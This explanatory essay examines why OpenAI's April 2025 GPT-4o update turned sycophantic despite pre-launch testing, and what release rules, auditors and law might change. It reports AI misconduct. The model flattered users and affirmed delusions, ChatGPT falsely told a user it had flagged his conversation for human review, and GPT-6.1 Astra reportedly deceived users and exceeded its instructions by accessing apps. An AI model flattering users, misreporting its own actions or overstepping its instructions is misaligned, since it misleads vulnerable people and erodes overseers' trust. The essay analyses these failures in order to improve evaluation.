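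The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Memory also made the sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it generally does.

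Before the launch, the update went through four kinds of check.

| Check | What it covered | What it showed about the update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed test sets for mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good results |
| Spot checks | Experienced staff talked to the model and judged how it behaved | Some testers said it "felt" slightly off; some worried about its tone and style |
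| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Nothing about sycophancy, which no pre-release test tracked |
| Small A/B test | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between replies, and patterns of use | The users who tried it seemed to like it |

OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and company researchers were studying emotional reliance, but that work had not become part of the release process. Testers felt vaguely uneasy, but none explicitly named sycophancy as the problem. The company had to decide whether to act on their unease or on the good numbers, and it chose to launch.

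The update began to reach users on Thursday 24 April and reached all of them the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. When one user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*. By Sunday, OpenAI could see something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

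### Why a count of approval can't detect flattery

In an A/B test, a company randomly gives some users the old version and others the new one, then compares the results. This is a good way to tell whether a change caused a difference. The problem in April was the choice of what to compare.

Suppose someone plans to leave a steady job to sell candles and has forgotten the cost of the wax. The old version points this out, and the new one calls the plan brave. The user, unaware of the mistake, may well give the new version's reply a thumbs-up. If 60% of rated replies get a thumbs-up in the old version and 63% in the new one, the answers could have become more accurate or more flattering. Testing more people would make the company surer that approval had risen, but would not show why.

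The A/B test was also a poor check on this update because OpenAI had just trained the model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A model trained to win approval should do well on a test that measures approval, even if its answers are no better.

Like the long studies of chatbot use, a small A/B test can miss rare and severe harm. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* reports that OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. At that rate, a test group of 10,000 would include only about seven such people.

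The company could keep running A/B tests but measure something else, such as how often each version agrees with a user who has stated something false. It could also test this before any user sees the update, by sending both versions messages that contain a planted mistake. If the old version accepted 10% of the mistakes and the new one 20%, about 200 messages per version would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. This test would not cover replies where there is no fact to check, such as one that encourages a user's anger at their sister. People other than the user would need to judge whether the advice in those replies was sound.

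Sycophancy has sources other than user feedback, so the test would have been necessary even without the new reward signal. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, measured 13 versions of openly available models at different stages of training. Even models that had only learned to predict text deferred to claims in the prompt. Giving up a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent at that stage but present in every model after further training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) also finds some forms of sycophancy before any training on preferences. In every family of models tested, replies that validate the user became much more common after developers trained the models on example answers. Neither study examined GPT-4o, but both are a good reason to test every update for sycophancy, including those that don't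 use ratings.

### What OpenAI promised and what followed

OpenAI's two statements contained these main promises:

- to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B test looks good;
- to add tests for sycophancy to the release process, and to improve its other evaluations and A/B tests;
- to give more weight to spot checks, and in some cases to let volunteers try a model before launch;
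- to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction when training on feedback;
- to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

OpenAI has since reported a large fall in sycophancy. In targeted tests, GPT-4o gave sycophantic replies 14.5% of the time and GPT-5, released in August 2025, less than 6%, according to PCWPlus.hu's *Egy korszak véget ér*. Early figures from ordinary use showed falls of 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. These are the company's own measurements, but outside evidence is consistent with them. Researchers at City University of New York and King's College London tested several chatbots with a simulated user who had delusions. 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety* reports that a newer ChatGPT model and Claude responded much more safely than Grok and Gemini.

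OpenAI has also added reminders to take breaks and alerts for parents whose children say they plan to harm themselves, according to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. But in October 2026, the non-profit Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk after finding failures in five areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*).

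The best evidence that a warning can now stop a launch is OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, shortly before its planned October release. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that the company's head of safety systems said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what it was asked to do without checking back. OpenAI had expected the model to be much better at working without human help, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, so cancelling it meant giving up a large expected improvement. In April 2025, the company had used its deception tests mostly to track progress, not to block launches.

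Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra was still an easier decision than the one about GPT-4o. An agent that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a worse product, so cancelling it served both safety and sales. The May 2025 promise matters most when users like the fault, which was not the case here.

### A user who tried to report the problem

The problems continued after OpenAI restored the old GPT-4o. In May 2025, a Canadian user named Allan Brooks spent nearly a month in a conversation in which ChatGPT convinced him that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet and that the fate of the world depended on him. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, analysed the transcripts, which run to more than a million words, in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025).

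When Brooks realised what had happened, he told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know. It replied that it was escalating the conversation for review. When he doubted this, it assured him that it had flagged the conversation by hand. Hours later, it reported that the case was awaiting human review as a serious incident. These claims were false. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT cannot start a human review or see whether any automatic system has flagged a conversation.

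Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team, describing severe psychological effects and offering the transcripts. The first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT called him and what it remembered about him. After he objected, a second reply gave general advice about false statements by AI and suggested he give bad answers a thumbs-down. A third attempt went no better. Adler acknowledges that support staff receive an enormous number of messages and that many of them aren't trained to help someone in a crisis.

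Ratings are a poor warning system, even when users are advised to use the thumbs-down button. Someone who believes a chatbot's flattery has no reason to rate it badly, and by the time they stop believing it, they may have approved hundreds of replies.

Adler also tested whether software could have detected the problem. OpenAI had developed classifiers for this kind of behaviour in its research with MIT and made them public, and Adler ran some of them on the conversation afterwards. In a sample of 200 messages, they labelled more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages as showing "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% as affirming that the user was unique, according to *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals*. Futurism points out that OpenAI had not said whether it was using the classifiers itself.

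These percentages come from one extreme conversation. A company would have to run the classifiers on ordinary conversations too to know whether they would make a useful alarm. If they also flagged unwavering agreement in half of all chats about recipes, staff would get more false alarms than they could handle. The false promises would have been much easier to catch, because a tester only has to ask the chatbot to report a conversation to its maker and see whether it claims to have done so. Adler recommends testing for this regularly and giving the model an accurate list of its own features.

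### Why warnings come late or carry little weight

OpenAI's testers at least had a say before the launch. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who do red teaming or related work, and 11 said this work started only after the software had been built. Four said it sometimes started just before release. By then, fixing a serious problem is expensive and delays the release.

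Some managers made clear which result they wanted. One tester recalled that on the fifth day of an exercise, the boss hinted that the defending team should win. In another project, testers found they could get into a weather forecasting system and pause its sensors. Their leaders were at first amused by the fake disaster reports the testers produced, and considered using them for promotion. Once the attacks exposed a flaw that the defenders could not repair, the leaders ordered the testers to stop.

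The testers often had little standing. In one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers, and another team consisted of four part-time interns. Regulation didn't necessarily help. One tester checked whether the chatbot would repeat any of the four to five thousand sensitive terms on a government list, but this does little to show whether it might mislead a lonely pensioner. An engineer at an online shop said of safety compliance that "we'll aim to be the second least", reasoning that regulators would punish only the worst company.

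Few of the people Ren and colleagues interviewed used research with users to decide what to test. When asked whom they were protecting, interviewees gave vague answers that differed widely. One exception was a therapy chatbot team that arranged for a counsellor to support test users who showed signs of distress.

More than half of the participants had less than a year's experience, and five were university researchers. The interviews are good evidence of how an organisation can suppress a finding, but not of how often this happens, especially outside China. But practitioners in other countries described similar pressure to launch in the interviews about hazard analysis.

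Researchers who study AI safety also run fewer tests with people than they would like. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, surveyed 93 experts and interviewed 17. In every discipline they compared, experts valued such research more than they practised it. Experts also rated how much different obstacles had affected them, from 0 to 4. Lack of time scored 2.6, lack of funding 2.3 and lack of participants 1.8, while doubts about whether the results would be useful or robust scored only 1.2. One interviewee had abandoned a study that would have cost $300,000, while another said computational work cost less than $1,000 per paper.

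Researchers' preferences also mattered. Technical researchers were less in favour of methods involving people than social researchers were, and some distrusted qualitative evidence or disliked messy data. Several interviewees objected that existing experiments with people were badly designed. Most of those surveyed worked at universities, so their answers explain the shortage of established methods better than they explain any company's decision to launch.

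Bo and colleagues also warn against "human-washing", meaning superficial tests with people that make a result look more valid than it is. The GPT-4o case shows how easily this could happen even when no one intends to mislead, because the A/B test involved more real users than any other check but its result was wrong.

Model documentation suggests that many developers never consider harms from interaction. *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, by Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, examined 461,181 model cards, the documents that describe models on the sharing site Hugging Face, as of July 2024. Only 14% had a section on risks, down from 17% in 2022, and most of those sections contained just the site's unfilled template. The researchers also compared the risks developers mentioned with those in academic work and in reports of real incidents.

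| Type of harm | Share of developers' risk mentions | Share of risks in academic work | Share of reported incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance and loss of human control | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |
| Malicious use, including fraud and manipulation | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |

The row on malicious use mostly concerns people who use AI to deceive others, such as scammers with fake videos, rather than products that manipulate their own users. Over-reliance is also rare among the incidents, but these come from news reports, which seldom cover a person who slowly stops checking a chatbot's answers. Many model cards also describe components that other people will turn into products, so the cards' writers may not know who the users will be. That is a fair excuse, but it means the product's maker has to do the work.

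### The case for launching quickly

OpenAI argues that no set of tests will catch everything, and that real use helps it find subtle problems, such as a change of tone. People had also begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more often than a year earlier, and the company says it had not made this a main concern of its safety work. Tests designed around earlier uses could have missed problems with this one. Delaying an update can also do harm if the update would fix dangerous faults in the version people already have. Some experts in the survey add that companies change their models too often to test every version with people.

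These are good arguments for watching a product closely after launch, and OpenAI did withdraw the update within days. They are weaker as a defence of launching it, because some testers had already noticed a problem. Learning from real use also depends on hearing from users, and Brooks wrote to the company three times without a relevant answer. As for speed, five major updates in a year is about one every ten weeks, which leaves time for a test that takes a few days.

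### Release rules, auditors and the law

A release rule states in advance what will stop a launch. Experienced testers can nearly always find something they dislike, so a company that let every qualitative warning block a release might never release anything. A workable rule could pause the launch instead. For example, if two testers separately say that a model feels wrong, the team could have three days to work out what they mean and test for it. With GPT-4o, the team might have compared replies from the old and new versions, noticed the flattery, and sent both versions the 200 messages with planted mistakes. Even if this happened with every major update, it would add only about five short investigations a year.

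The rule should also say who decides. A product manager whose bonus depends on the launch date is a poor choice, and so is anyone who can quietly change the criteria after seeing the results. OpenAI's promise to block launches on qualitative evidence is a start, but outsiders can't tell whether the company keeps it unless they can see the warnings it received.

Outside auditors could check this. In AI Nexus Daily's *Chatbots Need Guardrails to Prevent Delusions and Psychosis* (2026), Briana Veccione of the research institute Data & Society says that AI companies are "grading their own homework" and that independent researchers have no established way to examine chatbots in enough depth. Georgetown Law (2025) recommends audits and public disclosure to reduce harm from sycophancy. In November 2026, OpenAI began to let four outside organisations work inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase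 of embedded assessments* describes their task as evaluating the company's safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models, which they could do without recruiting users.

Reuters reported in December 2026 that six US companies, including OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. The commitment is voluntary, and its announced terms do not appear to require testing with users. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls, due by the end of January 2027, could still add that requirement.

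The EU's AI Act comes closer. Article 14 requires makers of high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. Article 9 requires testing before sale against measures chosen in advance, but makes real-world testing optional. Neither article expressly requires a usability test or a seeded-error test, although it is hard to see how else a maker could show that oversight works. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027 for most high-risk systems and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

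Even then, the duties will not cover a general chatbot just because people ask it for personal advice, so they would not have applied to the GPT-4o update. Regulators already expect user testing for many medical devices, but outside medicine, neither the Act nor the US commitment would clearly have required OpenAI to investigate its testers' concerns. The new US standards could close part of this gap by giving auditors access to testers' written comments as well as their scores, and by requiring companies to record their reasons when they launch despite a warning.
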